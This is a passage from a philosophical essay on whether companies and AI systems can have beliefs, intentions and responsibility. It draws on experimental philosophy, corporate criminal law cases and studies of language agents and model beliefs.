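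Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, so a reader who is certain that the United States feels nothing can take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism, or question the comparison with a brain. Baysan grants that a country may process as much information as a brain, but points out that one could still be conscious and the other not. List uses integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how far a system's information belongs to the whole and not to its parts separately. He tentatively concludes that group agents lack consciousness because their parts are too loosely connected. Most scientists who study consciousness don't accept the theory, so this is only a limited reason to reject group experience. Even if Schwitzgebel is right about a country of more than 300 million people, the case for consciousness is much weaker for a pump manufacturer with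 400 employees.

If a functionalist says that pain, like belief, is whatever plays a certain role, she faces Block's objection that the nation of China could then have a headache, and she will have trouble resisting Schwitzgebel's conclusion. If she says that only attitudes are defined by their roles, she needs to explain why pain is different. Her best explanation is probably that we can describe everything that makes a forecast useful as a belief by describing what it does, whereas a description of what pain does seems to leave out how it feels. Philosophers who think that a belief must be able to seem true to its owner will reply that her description of belief is incomplete too.

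### How people talk about Acme

These arguments rely heavily on what readers find believable. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) studied how people without philosophical training think about group minds. They asked participants to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., on a scale from 1 (sounds weird) to 7 (sounds natural). Five sentences ascribed attitudes or decisions, such as "Acme Corp. believes that its profit margin will soon increase." Their average scores ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five ascribed experiences, such as feeling excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7.

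Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will ascribe mental states to a company unless the states require phenomenal consciousness. They also asked people whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6 for the chair and 1.8 for the company Acme. Since a chair isn't much like a human body, they suggested that people may be reluctant to ascribe feelings to anything made up of other agents. Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian later found a similar pattern in Hong Kong, although people there distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did.

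Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offer a different explanation. Companies can't smile, cry or lie awake at night, so people may find it odd to ascribe joy or depression to them even if they have no view about consciousness. In their first study, 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh rated Knobe and Prinz's sentences. The basic contrast appeared again, with averages of 5.6 to 6.5 for attitudes and 1.6 to 4.0 for experiences. Another 22 students rated sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. Acme's having insomnia scored 2.0, close to the 1.9 for its getting depressed. The experience that sounded least odd was a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, which also leads most directly to something companies do.

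Knobe and Prinz had evidence that seemed to avoid this problem. They found that "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" sounded much more natural than "Acme Corp. is feeling upset", and found a similar difference for regret. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" mentioned what Acme was upset about or regretted. In a second experiment, they included this detail only in the sentences with "feeling". The combined results of the two experiments are below.

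| Wording | No topic given | Topic given |
|---|---|---|
| Acme is upset | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Acme is feeling upset | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Acme regrets | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Acme is feeling regret | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |

Sytsma and Machery concluded that the missing topic, not the word "feeling", had produced the difference Knobe and Prinz found. But when two sentences both include the topic or both omit it, the one without "feeling" always scores higher, so both the topic and the word may matter. Different groups of people rated the sentences, and "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely grammatical, so it would be better to have the same people rate all the combinations.

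A third study did use matched sentences. In it, a stockbroker explains that by "depression" he means a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes, and that Acme's low cash flow has put it in this state. He then concludes either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". Among 48 students, the average scores were 4.1 and 4.0 respectively. This is evidence against a large effect of the word "feeling", but a study of this size could easily miss a small one. The middling scores suggest that many students didn't fully accept the broker's definition of depression.

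Other experiments tested whether people are really thinking of the members when they ascribe attitudes to a group. Knobe had found that people tend to say an individual brought about a harmful side effect intentionally, but they don't say this of a helpful one, even if the individual cared equally little about both. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) found the same pattern with groups, and it persisted when people ascribed the intention to the group as a whole and not to each member. They conclude that ordinary people are collectivists about group intentions.

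Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*. People sometimes ascribed a mental state to a group while denying that any of its members had it. The experimenters then scanned people's brains as they read about the mental states of groups and individuals, or predicted what a group or individual would do. Brain regions used for thinking about other minds were about as active for groups as for individuals.

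These findings count against Quinton's view that we are only talking indirectly about the members. They also suggest that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't obviously require consciousness, since people who find it weird to say that Acme is in pain accept that it believes something about its profits. This helps the common-sense functionalist, but it doesn't refute Overgaard and Salice, because a concept can have requirements that people don't notice when they rate a sentence. They might notice this one only if asked whether Acme could believe something that would never seem true to it.

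The experiments can't show that companies have beliefs, because people can mean a sentence literally and still be wrong, as most people once were when they said that the sun went round the earth. Knobe, in Scientific American, presents the research as a way to understand how people think about the mind. To find out whether Acme believed that its profits would rise, we would have to know what belief requires and then look at how Acme worked. A scan of someone reading about Acme shows only what is happening in the reader's brain.

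## Treating an institution as an agent in morals and law

Suppose the law requires the pump manufacturer to consult its workers about alternatives before it closes a plant, and the company closes the northern plant without doing so. Its managers met the union several times, but only to discuss redundancy pay. Even if the company intended the closure, it doesn't follow that it is to blame for breaking its duty, since many creatures act intentionally without being responsible for what they do.

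### From intentional agent to moral person

Peter French held that companies are full members of the moral community, with the usual rights and duties. Ouyang and Shiner (1995) reconstruct his argument in *Organizations and Agency*.

1. Companies are agents in a sense that French takes from Donald Davidson.
2. Whatever is an agent in that sense is a moral person.
3. So companies are moral persons.

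On Davidson's account, someone is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. Jo might pour away your coffee, thinking it is old tea. She didn't mean to pour away your coffee, but she meant to pour away what was in the cup, so she is the agent. Don is not the agent when he spills a cup because somebody jogs his arm. By this standard, the manufacturer is the agent of the breach if it meant to close the plant, even if nobody there had heard of the duty to consult.

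Thomas Donaldson gave the standard counterexample to the second premise in *Corporations and Morality* (1982). A cat that crouches in front of a mouse intends to catch it, but nobody thinks the cat is a moral agent. Patricia Werhane used Robotron, her company staffed by machines, to make the same point. Ouyang and Shiner think Werhane misreads French, who meant only that an act is intentional under some description, not that companies have intentions of the human sort. That may be fair to French, but it makes his second premise harder to believe, because a weaker standard for agency admits more agents that aren't moral persons.

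Donaldson also proposed that a moral agent must be able to use moral reasons in making decisions and to control its own policies and rules as well as its individual acts. A cat meets neither condition, but a company might meet both, for example if its board decides that it is unfair to dismiss people just before Christmas and adopts a rule against it.

John Danley raised a different problem in *Corporate Moral Agency*. He argues that if a company's decision structure, including its charter, defines which acts are the company's, then the company can never act illegally. Whenever its staff broke the law, they would be acting outside the structure, and the act would be theirs alone. French could appeal instead to how people in the company really make decisions, but Danley thinks that a description of what people do no longer provides a standard for telling the company's acts from its employees'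 own.

For a functionalist, an act is the company's if it comes from the plans and practices that actually guide the company, whatever its charter permits. If managers skip consultation because the closure plan leaves no time for it, the breach is the company's. If one manager cancels the meetings because he hates the union, and the company would have stopped him had anyone noticed, the breach is much more plausibly his.

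### Pettit's argument from conversability

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies are responsible because they can speak for themselves, unlike cats and robots. His argument depends on a distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it.

If a friend asks whether you intend to come to her party, you normally make up your mind and say "I'll be there", which is an avowal. You could instead use your past behaviour to predict what you will turn out to want, which would be a report. If you avow an intention to come and then stay at home, you can say that you changed your mind, but you can't plausibly say that you had misread it. If you promise to come, you give up both excuses. People have a good reason to give up such excuses, since doing so makes their words more credible and others more willing to rely on them. Pettit calls an agent "conversable"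 if it can use shared words to commit itself in this way, in response to reasons.

Companies make avowals through authorised spokespeople. When the finance director of the pump manufacturer signs a loan agreement under the company's rules, she gives the company the intention to repay; she isn't guessing what the members want. Shareholders therefore can't refuse to repay the loan on the ground that she got the company's intention wrong.

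Pettit then sets out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a significant choice, be able to judge the options by shared standards, and be able to act on that judgement because it is the right one. He thinks conversable agents have these abilities in general, though ignorance, pressure or an obstacle may excuse them on a particular occasion. We also treat such agents differently from animals. Someone who scolds a dog for wetting the carpet is trying to condition it, whereas the union can tell the manufacturer openly what it expects and why.

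Pettit thinks a company refutes itself if it pleads that it can't make moral judgements, because to assert that it can't tell right from wrong it must already have the concepts of right and wrong. This seems too quick. A tourist who has memorised the English sentence "I don't speak English" can use it to tell the truth. The company's plea refutes itself only if it expresses the company's own judgement rather than just its lawyers' words, and a sceptic will doubt that it does.

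The company might plead instead that it knows right from wrong but can't make its staff comply. Pettit answers that most companies have the resources to set up the necessary monitoring, and that a company able to give itself this capacity effectively has it. He allows that it may need time, which could excuse a first or second failure. The manufacturer would therefore no longer have this excuse by its third plant closure.

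Pettit also gives a practical reason for blaming companies as well as individuals. Staff who take part in a harmful act often have reasonable excuses, such as having lacked information, followed precedent or feared for their jobs. If we accept their excuses and never blame the company, people could incorporate to do profitable harm with relative impunity. That is a good argument for penalising companies, but it would be just as good if companies had no minds and fines worked only by making their directors more careful.

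Pettit holds that companies form attitudes only when members subscribe to suitable words, and never through adjustments that no member registers. This could cause trouble for his view, because a company may gradually stop consulting its workers without anyone proposing or announcing the change. If Pettit is right, this habit isn't an attitude of the company's, even though it may guide the company's behaviour more reliably than its official statements do.

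### Corporate guilt

Some philosophers think that a responsible agent also needs what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as guilt and indignation. When a union is indignant with someone, it demands that he take its interests seriously, and people normally accept such a demand by feeling guilty. A wrongdoer who could not feel guilt could know that he had done wrong but would change his ways only to avoid punishment. He might also fail to notice much that matters morally, since guilt and indignation direct people's attention to it.

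Björnsson and Hess argue that if companies can have equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can have equivalents of guilt too. On their account, someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame, dwells on what she did, and is sad or angry with herself. She is ready to apologise, accept harsh treatment, compensate her victims and change her ways. She does these things at least partly because she did wrong and not because they will be useful to her.

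Björnsson and Hess then describe how their invented company Acme might do the same. A competitor publishes detailed evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. Acme investigates, finds that the accusation has merit, and its board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive assessment of the damage. Some employees also become more careful without deciding to. Their colleagues encourage this, and it gradually becomes normal there. Björnsson and Hess point out that all this could happen even if every member privately thought Acme had done nothing wrong.

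An obvious objection is that Acme is only protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may have a standing commitment to compensate anyone it harms, even at some cost. It may have adopted that commitment partly for its image, but people may also have evolved to take responsibility for strategic reasons, and that doesn't make each apology strategic. The best evidence would come from a case the company could have kept secret. Suppose the pump manufacturer's lawyer discovers the breach in April, and neither the union nor any official would ever have found out. If the company's procedures lead it to tell the union and compensate the workers anyway, fear of exposure can't be the explanation.

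Another objection is that indignant people want wrongdoers to suffer, and a company can't suffer. Björnsson and Hess deny that responsibility requires painful guilt. They add that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own habits, and that this unwelcome disruption can satisfy indignation as well as pain can. This second claim is hard to accept, because replacing an accounting system is also disruptive and unwelcome, and the victims of a wrong would get little satisfaction from learning that the company had been through something similar. If the felt quality of guilt matters for responsibility, as critics who tie belief to consciousness will probably say, a functional substitute won't be enough. Björnsson and Hess answer that they can't see what the feeling would add.

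Whether real companies have such capacities is an empirical question. Joel Bakan argues that many existing corporations fit the profile of a psychopath, who can recite moral rules but isn't moved by them. Two companies in the same business could differ in whether they are capable of guilt, depending on their procedures.

### Lammer-Heindel's dilemma about duties

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a report for the United States Congress stated that BP had a moral duty to pay affected residents. On Lammer-Heindel's analysis of such claims, to say that a person has a duty to do something is to say that she has access to reasons that justify doing it and no sufficient justification for failing to do it. This differs from saying that it would be good if she did it. It would be good if a water heater came on, but it has no duty to do so because it has no access to reasons.

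Lammer-Heindel argues that if "BP has a duty" means the same sort of thing as "John has a duty", it can be true only if BP can grasp reasons and act on them. He thinks we have no justification for believing that any institution can do this, and if none can, all such claims are false. If the words mean something different when we apply them to BP, we are equivocating. He prefers this second view and recommends translating claims about institutional duties into claims about what would be good.

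The translation loses the idea that BP owed the fishermen of the Gulf compensation. It would also have been good if a billionaire had compensated them, but he didn't owe them anything. Lammer-Heindel could say that BP's managers had a duty to arrange the payments. But if everyone who contributed to the spill has since left, the new managers never harmed the fishermen, and the natural explanation of why they must arrange compensation is that their company owes it.

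A functionalist can also accept that "duty" has one meaning and say that some claims about institutional duties are true. Lammer-Heindel rejects this option because he thinks access to reasons requires beliefs and beliefs require consciousness. A functionalist who denies that beliefs require consciousness can ask instead whether the manufacturer's procedures let it identify reasons to consult its workers and act on those reasons. If they do, the dilemma gives her no further cause to deny that the manufacturer had a duty. If they don't, she can't easily say that it had one, but she can still say that the board should have set up better procedures.

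### Four ways to find a company's state of mind

In 1246 Pope Innocent IV ruled that the Church couldn't excommunicate a corporate body such as the University of Paris, because it had no soul that could be damned. Lawyers inferred that such a body could still face worldly penalties. Many modern offences require knowledge or intention, so courts have developed at least four ways to decide whether a company had either.

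English courts have traditionally looked for a senior person whose mind counts as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had charged a shopper full price for washing powder it was advertising at a discount, because an assistant had put out ordinary packets and the store manager hadn't noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person because only those who directed the company, such as the board, could act *as* the company. Tesco was therefore not guilty.

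This rule makes large companies harder to hold liable than small ones, since their directors know less about what happens in them. The Privy Council loosened it in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), where Lord Hoffmann held that whose knowledge counts as the company's depends on the purpose of the statute. Parliament went further in section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under it, a company commits an economic offence such as fraud or bribery if a senior manager commits it while acting within actual or apparent authority. "Senior manager" covers anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in 2025, included a clause to extend the senior manager rule to every criminal offence.

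One American method of deciding what an organisation knows is to add together what its employees know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on thirty-one occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals of this size but hadn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved this instruction. But the offence also required wilfulness, and for that the court relied on evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties.

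Tollefsen writes that this "collective knowledge" doctrine has in many cases replaced the older rule, under which a company knows something only if at least one employee knows it. That probably overstates the doctrine's influence. In 2010, in a case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. A functionalist will also be cautious about the doctrine, because the General Motors ignition switch case suggests that a company can have all the information needed for a belief without having the belief.

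Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code lets a court consider a company's culture when deciding whether the company intended an offence. Under section 12.3, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can establish this by proving that the board or a senior manager was involved, that the company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" within the company or the relevant part of it. Prosecutors have seldom used these provisions, and some important statutes exclude them, including the chapter of the Corporations Act on financial services. It is also philosophically odd that a court can treat a company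 as having intended an offence because it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance, since the company may merely have been careless.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, defends a newer model she calls Systems Intentionality, on which companies both reveal and realise their states of mind through the procedures and practices they actually use. She compares a company to a cook following a recipe. If he creams butter and sugar, adds eggs and flour, and bakes the mixture, we can tell that he intends to make a cake. It makes no difference if a helper beats the eggs by machine or adds the flour in the mistaken belief that it will ruin the cake. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes his method, we should conclude that he intends to make pancakes.

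Bant draws three conclusions about companies. A company intends at least the coordinated conduct its system exists to produce, though whether it also intends the results depends on the system. It knows the system's critical features, because otherwise the system would work only by luck. If it claims that a harmful result was a mistake, it has to prove it. Steps the system leaves out count as evidence, and so does the company's response to earlier harm. French had argued in a 1984 paper on the Mount Erebus airliner crash that an organisation's failure to change after a disaster can affect how we judge its earlier conduct.

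In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably. The college, whose courses were paid for by government loans, had removed safeguards from its enrolment process although it knew that unsuitable people, or people who didn't realise they were enrolling, might stay enrolled until it could claim their fees. The law firm Ashurst notes in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* that the finding didn't require evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

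Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman reached a related view in separate reasons. Cheong writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, which would make four judges out of seven. Bant says only that this is arguable. Cheong also thinks that English courts have begun to reason in a similar way, without saying so, in negligence cases against parent companies. But the Australian case was about a civil penalty under consumer law, and judges have yet to settle how far the method extends to crimes that require intention.

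### The manufacturer in court

Suppose a wilful failure to consult is a crime. To be guilty, the company must have known of its duty and known that it wasn't meeting it. If the court may use any of the four methods, whichever country they come from, the result will depend on how the failure came about.

| What happened | Senior person | Added-up knowledge | Culture | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
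| The director in charge of both plants knew about the duty and ignored it, though the company normally consults | Guilty | Guilty, since one employee knew everything | Not guilty on this ground | Doubtful |
| A lawyer knew about the duty, a negotiator knew that the talks covered only pay, and an email between them went astray | Not guilty | Company knew, but wilfulness is doubtful | Not guilty | Probably a mistake |
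| This was the third closure without consultation, and junior staff had filed the union's earlier complaints without telling any director | Not guilty | Company knew, and its indifference suggests wilfulness | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

In the case of the stray email, the company counts as knowing that it had broken its duty only under the method of adding up knowledge. Functionalists should reject that conclusion, because the two pieces of information never came together to guide anything. If the lawyer and the negotiator usually exchanged such information, the company had a working way of finding out that failed once.

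The third closure is a better example of a company's own state of mind. The directors are ignorant, but the closure procedure reliably produces closures without consultation, and the company has twice responded to complaints by leaving it unchanged. Still, the procedure alone does not prove everything the crime requires. Its critical features include closing plants and talking about pay, so the company may know those features without knowing that the law requires anything more. The union's letters could supply the missing knowledge, but only if a letter that a clerk reads and files counts as informing the company. Functionalists will ask whether such letters ever affect what the company does.

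Bant's rule that the company must prove it made a mistake may be good policy, since the company has the best access to the evidence. But a court applying the rule can reach a verdict without establishing what the company intended. If the manufacturer loses its records in a fire and can't prove that the omission was accidental, the court will find that the manufacturer left out consultation deliberately, whether or not it did.

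### Whether the law ascribes attitudes to companies

Taken literally, Ludwig's claim that the law makes no provision for ascribing attitudes to legal persons is false. Section 12.3 of the Australian Code requires courts to attribute intention or knowledge to companies in certain circumstances. The judge in *Bank of New England* told the jury how to work out what the bank knew, as distinct from what any employee knew.

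Some of the law fits Ludwig's view better. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, the state of mind that mattered was a director's, and a legal rule made it count as the company's. The British rule of 2023 makes a company guilty when a senior manager is, without ascribing a state of mind to the company. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, gives the orthodox explanation that a corporation can think and act only through human beings. Someone who accepts this could read even the Australian Code as instructions for deciding when to treat a company as if it had an intention.

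Judges differ on whether corporate minds are real. Lord Hoffmann said in *Meridian* that there is no such thing as the company as such, only the rules that apply to it. Gordon's remark that corporations think through systems sounds more like realism, though she put "think" in quotation marks. Edelman wrote that the law treats a company as having an intention "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person". Two judges could both apply the Code and convict the same company even if only one of them believed that corporate minds were real.

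Ludwig could therefore defend a weaker claim, that no legal rule requires us to believe that companies literally have attitudes. This seems right, since maritime lawyers can sue a ship without anyone inferring that the ship has done wrong. But realists can answer that legal rules don't rule out corporate attitudes either. They can add that some of the evidence these rules make relevant, such as what a company's procedures produce and how it responds to complaints, is what a functionalist would look for.

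### Ascriptions that shape companies

Tollefsen proposes that ascribing attitudes to something helps to shape it, so courts do more than detect what companies already know. Her example is the Bank of New England. In her account, no single employee had connected the transactions with the reporting rule, but the court still ascribed that knowledge to the bank. In response, banks introduced training, compliance procedures and software that identifies withdrawals they have to report. These measures give a bank a reliable way to acquire the kind of knowledge that the court ascribed.

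A functionalist can accept this history and describe it as a false ascription that later became true of other banks. After a conviction, the pump manufacturer might likewise change its closure procedure so that nobody could move a machine until the lawyer and the negotiator had shared what they knew. If it then failed to consult again, that would be much better evidence of an intention. But a criminal court is supposed to decide what the defendant knew at the time, and a company that lacked the knowledge has reason to complain if it is convicted to give other companies the right structure.

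It is also unclear how much of the change came from ascribing knowledge and how much from the penalty. The court fined the Bank of New England more than a million dollars. A law that imposed the same fine for every unreported withdrawal, without mentioning knowledge, might have led banks to buy the same software. Tollefsen's case would be stronger if companies that critics accused of knowing something changed more than companies that faced the same costs without the accusation.

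Her other example, from outside the courts, is Philip Morris, which in 1999 began describing itself to employees and the public as a responsible company that was "working to make a difference". It did so under pressure from the public's rival story, in which the company knew its product killed people. A presenter told staff that the new story was the philosophical basis for selling a dangerous product responsibly. Tollefsen doesn't regard such influence as always good, but she argues that a story like this creates expectations that employees and outsiders can hold the company to.

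None of this requires that companies have minds. Tollefsen argued in *Groups as Agents* that some do, but she now says that her proposal can remain neutral, because the ascriptions may regulate only the minds and behaviour of individual people. If the union keeps saying that the pump manufacturer knew about its duty, the company may start to keep track of its duties, or a few managers may just become more careful around the union. One way to tell would be to see whether the company still consulted its workers after those managers had left.

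## Treating an AI system as an agent

Suppose the pump manufacturer has a computer program buy its steel. The program reads the sales reports, keeps a file of notes, writes plans and sends orders to steel merchants. In October it writes in its notes that pump orders will fall, writes a plan to cut steel purchases by a tenth by March, and starts buying less. The staff will soon say that the program believes orders will fall and intends to buy less steel. The functionalist argument that companies can believe and intend does not require a believer to be made up of people, so it may apply to the program too.

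### The parallel with organisations

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems can both be agents because both can meet the conditions for agency that he and Pettit proposed. Those conditions don't specify what an agent is made of, so its "hardware" can be biological, as in people and animals, electronic, as in robots and other AI systems, or social, as in organisations. List even suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, with people instead of chips as its hardware.

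If a company can be an agent by meeting these conditions, so can a computer system, and being a machine doesn't by itself rule that out. But the parallel doesn't show that any given system meets them. Evidence that the finance committee's forecast guides what the company buys doesn't show that the program's notes guide what the program buys. Someone who is certain that no program could believe anything also has a reason to reject the functionalist argument for companies, unless they can point to something that companies have and programs lack.

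*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) extends the parallel to free will. List holds that something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has different courses of action open to it, and controls what it does through its own intentional states. On this view, both companies and AI systems could have free will. Unlike Dennett, List treats a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals only as evidence of agency.

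List also excludes some simple machines. We can describe a chess computer equally well as a device that turns each position into a fixed next position, so he sees no need to say that it chooses its moves. By this standard, purchasing software that cuts the steel order whenever enough sales representatives tick "deferred" doesn't choose either. The new program might choose what it buys, because nobody could write a short rule that predicts its purchases. But the lack of such a rule isn't enough, because no short rule predicts the weather either, and we don't explain the weather by beliefs and goals. Beliefs and goals must also successfully explain what the program buys.

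### Language agents in Smallville

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss what they call language agents, in which a larger program gives such a model memory and the ability to observe and plan. They argue that, on most theories of belief and desire, these agents have both.

Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville.

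1. The program described the agent's surroundings in English sentences and added them to a file, the agent's "memory stream".
2. The language model scored the memories for importance and picked out those relevant to the agent's situation.
3. The model drew general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships, and these went into the file too.
4. The model wrote a plan for the day, which guided what the agent did unless events led the model to revise it.

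One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider what different theories imply about such an agent.

- On one common view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The agent's behaviour before the party fits this pattern.
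- An interpretivist will note that without the goal of holding a party, it would be hard to explain why the agent had all those conversations.
- Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are states that we can evaluate as true or false (or as satisfied or not), that cause behaviour, and that mostly fit commonsense psychology. Sentences in the memory stream seem to do all three.
- Lewis defined beliefs and desires by their commonsense roles. The programmers built the agent's files to play those roles.

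The answer is less definite on Schwitzgebel's theory, because a typical believer is also disposed to have certain conscious experiences. An agent with all the other dispositions but no experiences would be a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also make an exception for scientific functionalism, which they call psychofunctionalism. Language agents work so differently from people internally that anyone who defines belief by its role in human psychology may deny that they have beliefs. Rupert made much the same objection to group minds, and it applies to the steel-buying program as much as to the company.

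The argument from Lewis's theory is incomplete, because a file that programmers intend to work as a belief does so only if the agent relies on it in the right way. If the steel-buying program wrote "orders will fall" in its notes but then bought steel according to last year's pattern, the note would be like a closure plan that remains in a company's template after everyone has stopped acting on it.

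The notes also depend on a lot of background information that isn't in the file, so the language model must supply it. To connect falling orders with steel, the program has to use the facts that pumps contain steel, that unsold steel takes up space, and that customers who cut their budgets buy less. Anyone who thinks that having one belief requires having many others therefore needs to know whether the model has concepts and beliefs or only produces suitable sentences.

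### Concepts and beliefs inside a language model

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that language models use internal representations, as biological minds do, and that these explain part of what the models do. The alternative is that they rely entirely on memorising and looking things up, like a company whose staff look up every action in a giant manual instead of making forecasts.

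Some evidence supports him. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found parts of one family of language models that tracked where places are and when events happened, even when the text given to the model was reworded. This is far from having a concept of an order, but it is hard to explain if the model only repeats phrases. The steel-buying program can also write sensibly about the southern plant closing or the northern plant making a profit, which suggests that it meets Evans's Generality Constraint. A sceptic will reply that language models are built to recombine words, and that doing so doesn't show that they recombine thoughts.

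The usual objection to ascribing beliefs to a language model is that it gives inconsistent answers when people reword a question. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that accurate internal beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has any is largely an empirical question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, also checks whether a model answers related questions consistently, and larger models passed this check more often.

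In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to order the test or take a bet.

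They then asked whether a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, could account for all sixteen answers. If the model has a degree of belief that the patient is ill, *z* should represent it, and the model should become more willing to order the test as *z* rises. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*)

where β is positive and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, if α is 2.2 and β is 2, the model is equally likely to order or refuse the test when *z* is about 0.25, and orders it about nine times in ten when *z* is 0.5. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

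This worked well for the most capable models. When such a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions ranked the cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, which were also more easily swayed by wording. Many of them needed a higher *z* before acting if the choice was framed as a bet, even when the stakes were the same. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

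Smolin and Wilder also cite contrary findings, such as a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues in which models' stated confidence didn't match their actions, and a 2026 paper by Chacha Chen and colleagues in which models' probabilities broke the rules of probability. They point out that people are inconsistent in these ways too.

An interpretivist should find the results impressive, at least for short decisions of this kind. They give a functionalist less support, because a single number could also explain the behaviour of very simple things. An automatic weather station might use one humidity reading to set sixteen different dials, and we could then predict some of the dials from the others. The language model's case is stronger because it answers questions about patients, games and experiments in ordinary English, and because a formula fitted to two of these areas also predicted decisions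 in the third.

The experiment didn't look inside the models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. Such states should be mostly accurate, cohere with one another, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model. The last condition matters most to a functionalist. If researchers found the pattern that stood for falling orders in the steel-buying program's model, they could alter it and see whether the program bought more steel.

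### Contact with the world

The agents in Smallville learned about their world only from written descriptions. A program that learns about orders only from sales reports is in the same position as the company when it relies on a clerk's reading, except that no clerk has read the reports. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that language agents needn't be limited to text, since some models can also interpret images or control robots. The steel-buying program could check a photograph of the stockyard against the order database and email a merchant if the two disagreed. This would give it the same kind of cross-check that the company gets from its pump counter and lorry weights.

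Enactivists think this is the wrong kind of contact. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that they think an agent must maintain its own boundaries, have standards that come from what it needs to survive, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude on these grounds that current language models aren't agents. The program doesn't need the steel it buys, and nothing happens to the program if it buys too much.

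Unlike an animal, the program has nothing at stake, but this seems to bear more on whether anything matters to it than on whether its notes are about steel. A retired buyer who helps out for fun also has nothing at stake in the work, yet he can have beliefs about steel. The enactivist can answer that he is still a living thing with other stakes. A functionalist will reply that his hunger plays no part in what he believes about steel.

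### Memory and goals

A language model by itself doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next. The memory file does, and it is a good memory by the standards Clark and Chalmers set for a notebook, because the program consults it constantly and acts on what it finds. But if the model rates the October sales report as unimportant and never retrieves it, the report is stored without affecting what the program does. Anyone with access to the file could also change "orders will fall" to "orders will rise", and the program would have a new belief without any evidence for it. A company's records are just as easy to tamper with, although people's memories are harder to alter.

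The case for goals is weaker. The program aims to keep steel costs down because someone typed that into it, so this may be only the company's goal for it. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested also adjusted their decisions closely to whatever costs and payoffs the prompt specified, which suggests that they take on goals for each task rather than have their own. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) compared how well models did on a task with how well they could have done had they used all their abilities. They found that most of the models weren't fully directed at the goals they were given.

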